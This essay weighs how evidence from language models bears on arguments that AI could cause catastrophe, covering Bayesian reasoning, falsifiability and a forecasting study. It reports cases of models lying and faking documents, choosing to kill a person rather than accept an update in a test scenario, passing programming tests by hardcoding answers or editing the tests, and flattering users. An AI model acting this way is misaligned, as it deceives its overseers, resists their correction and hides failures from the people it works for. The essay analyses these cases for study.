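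Surveying only the people who still work on AI risk could make a group look much more stubborn than it was. Suppose a hundred people put the risk at 50%, and then all of them give up fast takeoff. Sixty lower their estimates to 2% and leave the field, while the other forty lower theirs to 45% and stay. The group's average has fallen from 50% to about 19%, but a survey of those who stayed would find a drop of only five points.

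## Why is the same language-model evidence read both ways?

When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, nobody had a general-purpose AI system to study. People who argue about AI catastrophe can now study language models, but they disagree about what the models show. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began talking like a Nazi and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares took this as evidence that AI systems have alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues took it as evidence that they have human ones.

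If both sides can explain any behaviour with their own theory, no behaviour will change either side's mind. But people can also disagree about evidence because they are comparing different theories, or because the evidence is weak.

### How much an observation can show

An observation favours one theory over another only if it was more probable under the first. As with the Olympiad forecasts, the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it was, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is close to one, everyone should keep roughly the odds they started with.

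Suppose a firm wonders whether its bookkeeper is honest or a skilled thief. An honest bookkeeper's accounts balance in 99% of months, and a skilled thief's in 95%. A month of balanced accounts favours honesty by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A month when they don't balance favours theft by a factor of 0.05/0.01, or 5. So the firm is right to give more weight to a month when the accounts don't balance than to one when they do.

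Evidence from good months can still accumulate. If each month were an independent test, five years of balanced accounts would favour honesty by a factor of about 12. They would favour honesty by much less if the thief had found a trick that works every month.

After something has happened, it is easy to exaggerate how strongly your own theory predicted it. What people wrote beforehand is a better guide.

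### Six cases of "alien drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares give their evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement. They want to distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose stranger drives happen to line up with helpfulness in normal conditions. Since both would usually be helpful, they look at unusual cases:

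1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that could spread itself.
2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person rather than accept an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks.
4. Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
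6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say this is what the theory of alien drives predicts, and not what we would expect if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a person. They add that the behaviours are rare, since most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic.

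Both sides could be right, because each compares the hypothesis that AI has alien drives with a different alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of at least one major chatbot praising Hitler by 2025 was 5% if niceness is easy, 20% if AI has alien drives, and 40% if it picks up its drives from human writing. Grok's behaviour would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by a factor of four, which is the comparison one side has reported, and human drives over alien drives by a factor of two, which is the comparison the other side has reported.

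The supplement contains better evidence of strangeness than the six cases. When two models talk to each other for long enough, they can drift into very odd gibberish. GPT-5 writes tortured prose that other models rate as delightful. According to one anecdote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. S.K., a forum user who answered Barnett and colleagues' essay line by line, adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals. None of this looks much like ordinary human ambition or prejudice. But most of it is fairly harmless, and most of the harmful behaviour in the six cases is of a kind that people also show.

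It isn't clear that human drives would make AI safer. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent people should also accept AI systems that are morally similar to people, and they point out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent. S.K. replies that aligning such systems might be no easier than stopping Germans from becoming Nazis. S.K. also thinks that a superintelligent person would have to win over others to commit genocide and rebuild civilisation. Developers, however, can run a million copies of one model. If one person in a thousand would abuse absolute power, the other 999 can resist, but if the copied model would abuse it, so would every copy.

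The rarity of misbehavior doesn't distinguish the theories well either. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect models to behave well in normal use, because developers train them to. The theories differ more about how models behave in unfamiliar conditions. Barnett and colleagues object that many of the strangest examples come from people who deliberately searched for inputs that make models misbehave, and that a superintelligence needn't face such inputs. That is a fair point about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't cover Grok. According to S.K., Grok changed after an xAI employee added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If so, a developer's careless instruction was enough to make the model misbehave.

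### "Selectively permeable"

Collier complains that the book's thesis seems "selectively permeable to evidence". In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares include facts that support their argument and fall back on pure reason when the facts don't.

One of Collier's examples is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. The book uses Sydney to illustrate how AI can develop in alien ways. Collier thinks Sydney behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which she finds easy enough to understand, and notes that developers have since mostly fixed this kind of behaviour. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agrees that the same fixes might not work on much more capable systems, but objects that the book presents Sydney's behaviour as evidence without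 mentioning those fixes.

Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour little weight for two reasons, and only the first justifies treating good and bad behaviour differently. Developers repeatedly reward models for sounding friendly, so a model would probably sound friendly whatever was going on inside it. Failures that persist despite this training are therefore more informative. The second reason, given in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, is that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

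Their other reason is that lessons from language models may not apply to superintelligence, for example because AI might rewrite itself or a breakthrough might produce a very different kind of system. But this weakens the evidence from failures as well. If superintelligence will be too different for ChatGPT's good manners to count as evidence about it, Grok's outburst doesn't count either. Anyone who applies this reason only to the good manners is doing what Collier describes.

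Collier's best example is the book's argument that we should expect alien values because developers train AI systems instead of designing them by hand. According to her, Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand and expected its values to change suddenly as it improved itself. If he was nearly certain of alien values either way, learning that developers train AI should hardly have changed his confidence, by conservation of expected evidence. He could consistently call it additional bad news only if learning that AI was designed by hand would have reassured him somewhat.

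Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plots. S.K. answers that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. On that view, the absence of plots is almost as likely with hostile AI as with friendly AI, so it is little evidence for either.

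Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies fit both a generous co-worker and a poisoner, but people eat them because they already know that very few co-workers are poisoners. With AI, people disagree about that starting point. Someone who began with a one-in-a-million chance of hostile AI and someone who began at 90% will both stay where they were. AI developers have also spent months rewarding their models for looking generous, which nobody has done with the co-worker.

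Much of the disagreement about the starting point comes from different analogies for training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes, but people still invented birth control and had fewer children. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, which they think makes it more like upbringing. A child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. S.K. objects that many societies have condemned sex outside marriage with much less success. If upbringing is the right analogy, it suggests that training works least well where disobedience is most tempting, and taking over the world might be very tempting to an AI that could do it.

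### Does understanding human values refute the older claims?

Language models have also behaved better than many people expected. GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives sensible answers to moral questions. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore consider alignment easier than they once did.

His argument depends on separating three things:

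- **Understanding:** the AI can work out what people value.
- **Specification:** people have something they can consult that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones.
- **Caring:** the AI acts on those values.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected the obstacle to be getting an AI to understand what people value. Understanding alone doesn't provide a specification, because an AI that knows what people value might lie about it or stay silent. But people can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement nearly as good as an average person's. He concluded that specification was turning out easier than MIRI had claimed, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about what people value.

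Soares answered, in a reply Barnett quotes, that past arguments assumed AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing people, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". The usual reason for thinking so is that experience corrects false beliefs but not unwanted preferences. For example, an AI with false beliefs about physics will design bridges that fall down, but it can design good bridges without caring about people.

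The older texts support parts of both accounts. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a man whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The man has a device that makes whatever he specifies happen, and he asks it to move her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the person values.

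In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He seems right, since the device in the essay has no mind and so can't fail by misunderstanding. The essay also treats genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" as a separate case, so it doesn't predict that something like GPT-4 would misbehave. *Complexity of value*, a page he last edited in 2016, is about how much information an AI's preferences would need if it couldn't learn any more from people. GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it isn't a counterexample.

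Soares's texts are better evidence for Barnett. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Barnett also quotes him as writing that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the serious question was how to make sure that the objectives people specify are correct. That concern about specification is separate from whether the AI cares.

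A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes included both worries, and its account has proved fairly accurate. It described writing out people's full intentions by hand as implausible, but suggested that AI could learn them from examples, as it learns to recognise cats. Developers would still have to make the AI pursue what it had learned.

Their expectations about timing were less accurate. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line. Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had expected such good language ability so early, and said this had changed some of their models of AI.

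Barnett is right that MIRI presented specifying human values as a serious difficulty of its own, and that language models have made it look easier. But Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that making AI care about those values was always part of their argument, and GPT-4's understanding of them doesn't show that anybody can make an AI care.

How much this should change someone's estimate depends on what they believed before. Suppose success requires both a good specification, with a 30% chance, and an AI that cares about it, with an independent 20% chance. The chance of success is then 6%. If evidence from GPT-4 raises the chance of a good specification to 90%, the chance of success triples to 18%, but the chance of failure is still 82%. Someone who had always put the chance of a good specification at 90% would already have put the chance of failure at 82%, and has no reason to change that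 estimate.

AI's early understanding of human values might also help developers make it care about them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that AI systems now learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in training. If they had learned these concepts only shortly before superintelligence, developers would have had little time to use them in shaping AI's motivations.

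But a model that judges ordinary cases well could still be a poor guide for a powerful AI. If the model wrongly approves one plan in 10,000, a user who asks about ten plans will probably never see a mistake. An AI that searches through a million plans will find about a hundred that the model wrongly approves, and it will choose one of them if they score highest on its other goals.

### Cheating on tests

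In the same post, Barnett said he didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got its programs to pass tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. This is a milder form of the broom's mistake, because the model satisfied the tests instead of writing the working program the user wanted.

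One user reported that a language model apologised when he caught it cheating, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot, so it apparently knew it wasn't supposed to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues accept that such cheating is a concern and expect future risks to have precedents like it, but they think it is very far from evidence that AI will kill everyone.

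Language models' cheating on programming tasks is one of the more useful cases, because both sides had written something relevant in advance. A likelihood ratio of perhaps two or three in the worriers' favour seems reasonable for the claim that AI will sometimes follow the letter of a task rather than its intent, though Barnett can fairly say that occasional cheating isn't a dramatic failure. The ratio is much closer to one for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, since a system with no interest in power could also cheat at programming.

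Chatbot flattery is also read both ways. Collier says the reason for it is easy to understand, since flattery keeps people using the product, which makes the company money. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that ChatGPT's makers didn't intend it to feed people's delusions, and that the model itself will say that doing so is wrong. Christiano's point about measurable targets may explain this best, since a user's approval is easier to measure than their wellbeing.

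### Training on insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5 made for programming. It didn't appear when models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

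That last comparison is the most informative because the flawed code was acceptable when there was an innocent reason for it. This suggests that the models learned something about the character of an assistant who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives the worried reading that a small amount of narrow training can undo a model's safety training. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the hopeful reading in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, where they call the result a minor positive update. If bad behaviours come together, good ones may too, so developers might improve many by training on one. They say this makes weak AI look more useful than they would have expected.

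Their view isn't completely closed to good news. They admit to some surprise, so this evidence should count slightly against them. They doubt that it matters for superintelligence, partly because the model's concept of goodness is probably a poor copy of the real thing. Llama 2, for example, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

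Both points are reasonable but incomplete. If weaker AI is more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares expected, it should also help more in aligning stronger AI, as on MacAskill's ladder, and that help could matter later.

### Models that resist replacement

Anthropic's hypothetical scenario is closer to what people fear. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nine out of ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, "showed (or at least acted out)" a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Barnett and colleagues include this among the behaviours they call human and rare. It was common within the scenario, but few users will put a model in such a situation.

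People worried about AI catastrophe had predicted this kind of result, because Bostrom's 2014 argument that AIs would gather power also applies to staying unchanged. But a model that imitates human writing has also learned from many stories in which people and machines kill to survive. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that it is easy to make an AI nice. It would probably be about as likely with human drives as with alien ones, so it does little to show which the model has.

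The number of scenarios a laboratory tries also matters. If each of twenty independent scenarios has a 5% chance of producing something shocking, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance also rises with the number of laboratories running tests. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Claude appears in so many of the worrying examples because other companies barely run tests like these, so the examples can't show that Claude is the worst.

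Before Claude Opus 4 was released, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that an early version would readily take part in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited that kind of reasoning. Anthropic believed the final version was roughly in line with other models on the market. Extreme actions had become rare and hard to produce, though they were still more common than in Anthropic's earlier models.

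Barnett and colleagues think AI becomes safer as people find faults and reduce them. To Yudkowsky and Soares, the fault shows what lies beneath the model's pleasant behavior, and the fix may have improved only that behavior. Finding a fault and then reducing it is fairly likely under both theories, so it is weak evidence for either one over the other. Anthropic also had no results for the final version on Apollo's original tests and judged it by similar scenarios instead, which makes the improvement harder to measure.

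## What could be observed in time that would count against the conclusion?

If finding and fixing faults in today's models is weak evidence either way, what would be strong evidence, and could anyone see it while there was still time to act? Some critics say that the people most worried about AI have never answered this.

### The charge

In 2024 Barnett replied to MIRI's announcement of its public communications plans, complaining that its researchers rarely made novel predictions about events before the disaster, which made their theories "appear unfalsifiable". He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be over 80% sure of doom should also be able to make new predictions about the years before it that others can check.

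Barnett and colleagues make the charge more precise in their 2025 essay. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about what training does to AI systems, and people are already training them. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, Barnett and colleagues say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

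This is hard to reconcile with their other complaint, that the theory predicts murderous plots nobody sees, because such a theory is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. They could reply that the theory did make the prediction and its defenders later explained away the failure. But that is a complaint about the defenders, and to check it we need to know what they wrote beforehand.

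### Popper's criterion

Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observation. "All swans are white" rules out seeing a black swan, so one black swan refutes it. "There is a black swan somewhere" could be proved by a single sighting, but it rules out no observation, because however many white swans people count, there may still be a black one they haven't seen.

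The claim that AI will one day kill everyone has no deadline, so a century without catastrophe wouldn't contradict it. Adding a date makes the claim falsifiable, but if the date is 2100, we would have to wait until 2101 to refute it this way.

Claims about what AI *can* do have the same weakness. One commenter in the 2024 discussion found that MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, implied an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The commenter thought these predictions had aged very well. But if chatbots in 2025 had lacked charisma, that wouldn't have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

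*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does better by Popper's standard than its critics suggest, because its claim would be refuted if somebody built superintelligence and people survived. But running that test means building superintelligence, which would kill everyone if the claim is true. Similarly, someone could test the claim "Every mushroom of this species is deadly" by eating one, but it would be safer to check the mushroom for a known poison. A comparable test for AI would look for something in weaker systems that the theory rules out.

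### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that whether a theory is falsifiable depends on whether it predicts something different from a rival theory. If, until it is too late, the theory that AI will kill everyone predicts the same events as the theory that it won't, then the hopeful theory is as unfalsifiable as the gloomy one. People then have to choose between them on other grounds, such as how plausible each was to begin with.

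Another commenter objected that falsifiability isn't symmetric. Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he never will, but his not returning tomorrow wouldn't refute the theory that he will someday. Kokotajlo replied that each day without a return is still slight evidence against the theory that he will.

I think both were right, because one was talking about strict refutation and the other about gradual evidence. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance each year of an AI disaster that kills a million people, and a second gives no chance. Ten years without such a disaster have a probability of about 82% under the first theory and 100% under the second, which favours the second by a factor of 1.2. But if the first theory implies that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win, ten such years before that point are certain under both theories, so they favour neither.

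Kokotajlo replies that both theories predict the same near future. If so, near-term events can't count as evidence for catastrophe. But Yudkowsky and Soares do count them, presenting Grok's outburst and the other disputed cases as what their theory predicts. They would have to give up those cases as evidence to use Kokotajlo's reply.

Kokotajlo also separated judging a theory from judging the people who hold it. He judged people by whether they avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong, as fortune-tellers do, or look for people to bet against, as good forecasters do. By that standard, he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others in the field. Barnett told him that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next few years.

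A commenter who had noticed MIRI growing more confident over the years made a different argument. By conservation of expected evidence, he or she argued, whatever made MIRI more confident could have turned out otherwise and made it less so. Someone replied that a mathematician can learn that a theorem is true without observing anything new. But he also listed what had changed his own mind, including the visible flaws in other people's plans for alignment, and predicted from this that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. People can check that prediction before it is too late, and it would be wrong if most careful researchers came to accept such a theory.

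### Can we know the end without the path?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they predict "endpoints, not pathways". In 2024, their defenders gave several examples of endpoints that are easier to predict than the paths to them. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has less than a one in a billion billion chance of lasting an hour, though nobody can say when it will decay. Everyone knows that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat its human opponent, even though nobody can predict its moves.

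Radioactive decay and chess against Stockfish are real cases where people can predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But physicists have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and Stockfish has beaten people many times, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Barnett also objected that the chess comparison assumes too much. Chess has two players, one can win only if the other loses, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. AI might "win" by becoming richer than people or by killing them, which would be very different outcomes for people.

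Someone who knows the endpoint can usually say something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. A strong player watching Stockfish beat a human will usually see the human's position get worse well before checkmate. An argument that people will lose to AI without their position visibly getting worse first has to assume that misaligned systems will hide their goals until they can win, and that assumption needs its own support.

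Endpoints are easiest to predict when the claim is only that something is possible. People could tell from watching birds that flight was possible, centuries before anyone built an aeroplane. Human brains show that intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that they are the best physics allows. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He objected to the claim that doom is more than 80% likely without a global pause, and the example of birds does not support that claim.

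### Would there be early signs?

A third reply is that critics are demanding evidence that wouldn't exist yet even if the theory were true. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until AI systems are very capable. On this view, if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about future systems able to carry it out. The reader added that when researchers deliberately produce such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

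The logic is sound, for the same reason that a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence that an animal didn't exist. But someone who gives this reply should also be able to say when the signs would appear, because otherwise her confidence never has to fall. Suppose she is 50% confident in the catastrophe theory and agrees with her critics on a warning sign. She says that if she is right, the sign will first appear in one of the next five generations of AI models, with each equally likely. Her critics say it will never appear. After three generations without the sign, her confidence should be down to about 29%. After four it should be 17%, and after five it should be zero. If she then says she meant the sixth generation, she is protecting her theory the way Lakatos's astronomer did when he blamed a cloud of dust.

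### Asking both sides what would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to get people to name such signs in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts). The other eleven were worried researchers, whom the institute found mainly through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

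The sceptics and the worried participants read, argued online and talked in pairs for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out.

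Each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. The estimates also defined *existential catastrophe* narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They don't count a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI, so they leave out much of what people fear from a slow takeoff.

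Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change people's estimates as much as possible on average. An event that would change those estimates a lot scores badly if it almost certainly won't happen, as does a likely event that wouldn't change them. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Forecasters then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

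The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, by about one percentage point, from a starting gap of about 23.

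The answer might also increase the pair's disagreement. The worried member's estimate started at 22.9% and would rise to 30.5% if METR found these abilities or fall to 19.4% if it didn't. The sceptic's would stay close to 0.2% in both cases. Their estimates would therefore get closer only if METR didn't find the abilities, and nobody can be sure of that until the deadline.

Participants disagreed about whether a positive finding should make them more or less worried. Some worried participants said they would become less worried, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic said the models might have the abilities "only barely", and that a positive finding would probably make people work harder on safety. People now disagree about language models in the same ways, but these forecasters wrote down their interpretations in advance.

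### What each side said would move it

The table shows some of the events that would change at least one group's estimate. Each figure is a group's median answer, and the starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance it happens | Worried group: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
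| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 32% | 2% | 0.30% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
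| METR finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

So worried people can name observations that would greatly lower their estimates, and the charge that nothing could move them is false of this group. The pause and the fall in investment would lower those estimates by making it less likely that somebody will build superintelligence by 2100. Only the alignment solution and the researchers changing their minds would count against the view that superintelligence would kill everyone.

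Both of those depend on the judgement of people who are already worried. The worried group would choose the panel that decides whether the alignment solution is good enough. The five researchers are Christiano, Soares, Shah, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo, some of whom are much less worried than others. Similarly, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us what the information would be, and nobody will change their forecast if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to do so first.

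The hundredfold fall in computing is the closest of these events to a test of takeoff speed. The worried group's estimate would rise to 32% if this sudden progress happened, and their answers imply a slight fall, to about 23%, if it didn't. We would expect this pattern if speed was one of several reasons for their worry.

The sceptics were harder to move in that they were more likely to say an event would not change their estimates. One put the risk at one in a billion, and would have left it there even if the alignment researchers had halved their estimates. Low starting estimates partly explain this, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%. The METR finding would still raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. The sceptics mostly wanted demonstrations, particularly of lethal technologies and of AI seizing power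 for itself, and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments.

We shouldn't rely too heavily on any single number in the table. When the worried group spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a slightly clarified version, it was 17%. The disasters are a reason to worry more under the first estimate and less under the second. A person might worry more because they think AI able to kill 100,000 people is clearly dangerous, or less because they think a disaster on that scale would finally get governments to act.

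The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from faster economic growth in the United States, AI-written apps reaching the top of the charts, or a law requiring companies to test AI before release. Both groups would also learn little if AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The sceptics' estimate of the risk would then be 0.12% and the worried group's 20%.

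Most of these questions will be officially resolved in 2030, and an event can settle one earlier only if the answer is "yes". In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. It happened in 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to trust them less about how soon AI will reach a given ability, but a much weaker reason to distrust them about whether such an AI would kill anyone.

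*Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares the arguments of optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, likewise finds that they differ mainly over causes and forecasts, not morals. Observation could therefore settle the dispute in principle, but the two groups' expectations about the distant future help explain why it may not do so soon. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years (extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery) at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics' forecast of four more centuries of human control is also one that nobody alive today can confirm. But if people are still firmly in charge in 2070, most of the worried group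 will have been wrong about the date, and they should be less confident in the rest of their views about AI.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo's record shows that someone worried about AI catastrophe can make predictions with dates. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over more and more of AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the leading company races on and a misaligned AI wipes out humanity a few years later. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

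Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's group graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, around May 2029.

The group named dates, checked them and reported that progress had been slower than they had predicted. This counts against applying Barnett's complaint to everyone who is worried about AI. The group assessed their own predictions, but other people can check the measurements.

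The accuracy of the scenario's 2025 forecasts is little evidence about catastrophe, because someone who thinks AI will be easy to align could have made exactly the same forecasts. Slower progress than forecast is some evidence against a very early takeoff. It is weaker evidence about how long takeoff will last once it begins, because in the scenario the fastest progress comes after AI has automated most of the research.

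In the scenario, evidence that bears on catastrophe appears before the end, when researchers at the leading company find signs that their best AI is deceiving them and the company has to decide whether to stop. Suppose AI does automate most AI research, and investigators look hard for this kind of deception and find none. Any honest AI would pass. If the investigators would catch a deceptive AI 60% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds that the AI is honest by 1/0.4, or 2.5. If they would catch it only 5% of the time, the factor is about 1.05, and people worried about catastrophe can fairly say that they have learned almost nothing.

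Investigators can estimate how often they would catch a deceptive model by training some models to deceive them and counting how many they detect, though a model that learned deception by itself might be harder to find. So how far anyone can test the theory in time depends partly on how good people become at catching AI systems that lie.

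## Were the later arguments devised to save the conclusion?

Observing AI systems will settle little as long as nobody can reliably tell when an AI is lying, and critics often turn to the people who expect catastrophe. They suspect that these people chose the conclusion first and found arguments for it afterwards. That is a claim about what particular people thought and when, so it needs evidence from history and psychology beyond the fact that the conclusion survived.

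### Starting from the last line

Yudkowsky himself described this mistake in *The Bottom Line* (2007), where he imagined an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B and leaves out any that favour box A.

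Even if everything on the sheet is true, the arguer would have written the same last line wherever the diamond was, so that line is evidence only about which owner paid more. A curious inquirer would list the signs for both boxes, weigh them, and then write a probability at the bottom. Different signs would have led her to a different probability, so a reader can learn about the boxes from it.

Suppose there are ten signs, each with an independent 60% chance of pointing to the right box, and six point to B and four to A. A reader who starts with even odds and sees all ten should be about 69% confident in B. If the arguer mentions only the six signs for B and the reader thinks there are no others, she will be 92% confident. But if she knows that there were ten signs and that the arguer would have mentioned every one for B, she can infer that the other four pointed to A and return to 69%. So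 a one-sided list is still useful to a reader who knows how much the arguer left out.

Most real cases are less extreme. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described somebody who pencils in 65 as the answer when an unbiased look at the evidence would give 45, and ends up at 55. That person responds to evidence, so the conclusion is not fixed, but the final number is still too high.

### How experts defend a failed forecast

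The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond when their forecasts prove wrong. For a paper published in 1999, he asked specialists in world politics for forecasts and questioned them again once the outcomes were known. In 1988, for example, he asked about the next five years in the Soviet Union. Experts who were 80% confident were right only about half the time.

The experts who were wrong were almost as sure as the others that they had understood the situation. On a nine-point scale, those who had been right rated their understanding of the basic forces at work at 6.5 to 7.6 on average, depending on the subject, while those who had been wrong rated theirs at 6.3 to 7.1.

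Tetlock found that they defended their forecasts in five ways. The last column of the table shows what someone who had expected a fast takeoff might say.

| Defence | Example from world politics | A version about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never held | Real shock therapy would have prevented the inflation, but nobody tried it | AI would have taken off if developers had let it redesign itself |
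| Something unexpected got in the way | Privatization would have worked if the government had managed its money better | Nobody foresaw how many chips AI would need |
| It almost happened | The Soviet hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded | One more insight would have been enough |
| It will happen later | Hardline communists may still return to power in Moscow | The jump will come when AI reaches human level |
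| Such things are unpredictable | One failed forecast doesn't discredit a theory of politics | The theory predicts the endpoint, not the path |

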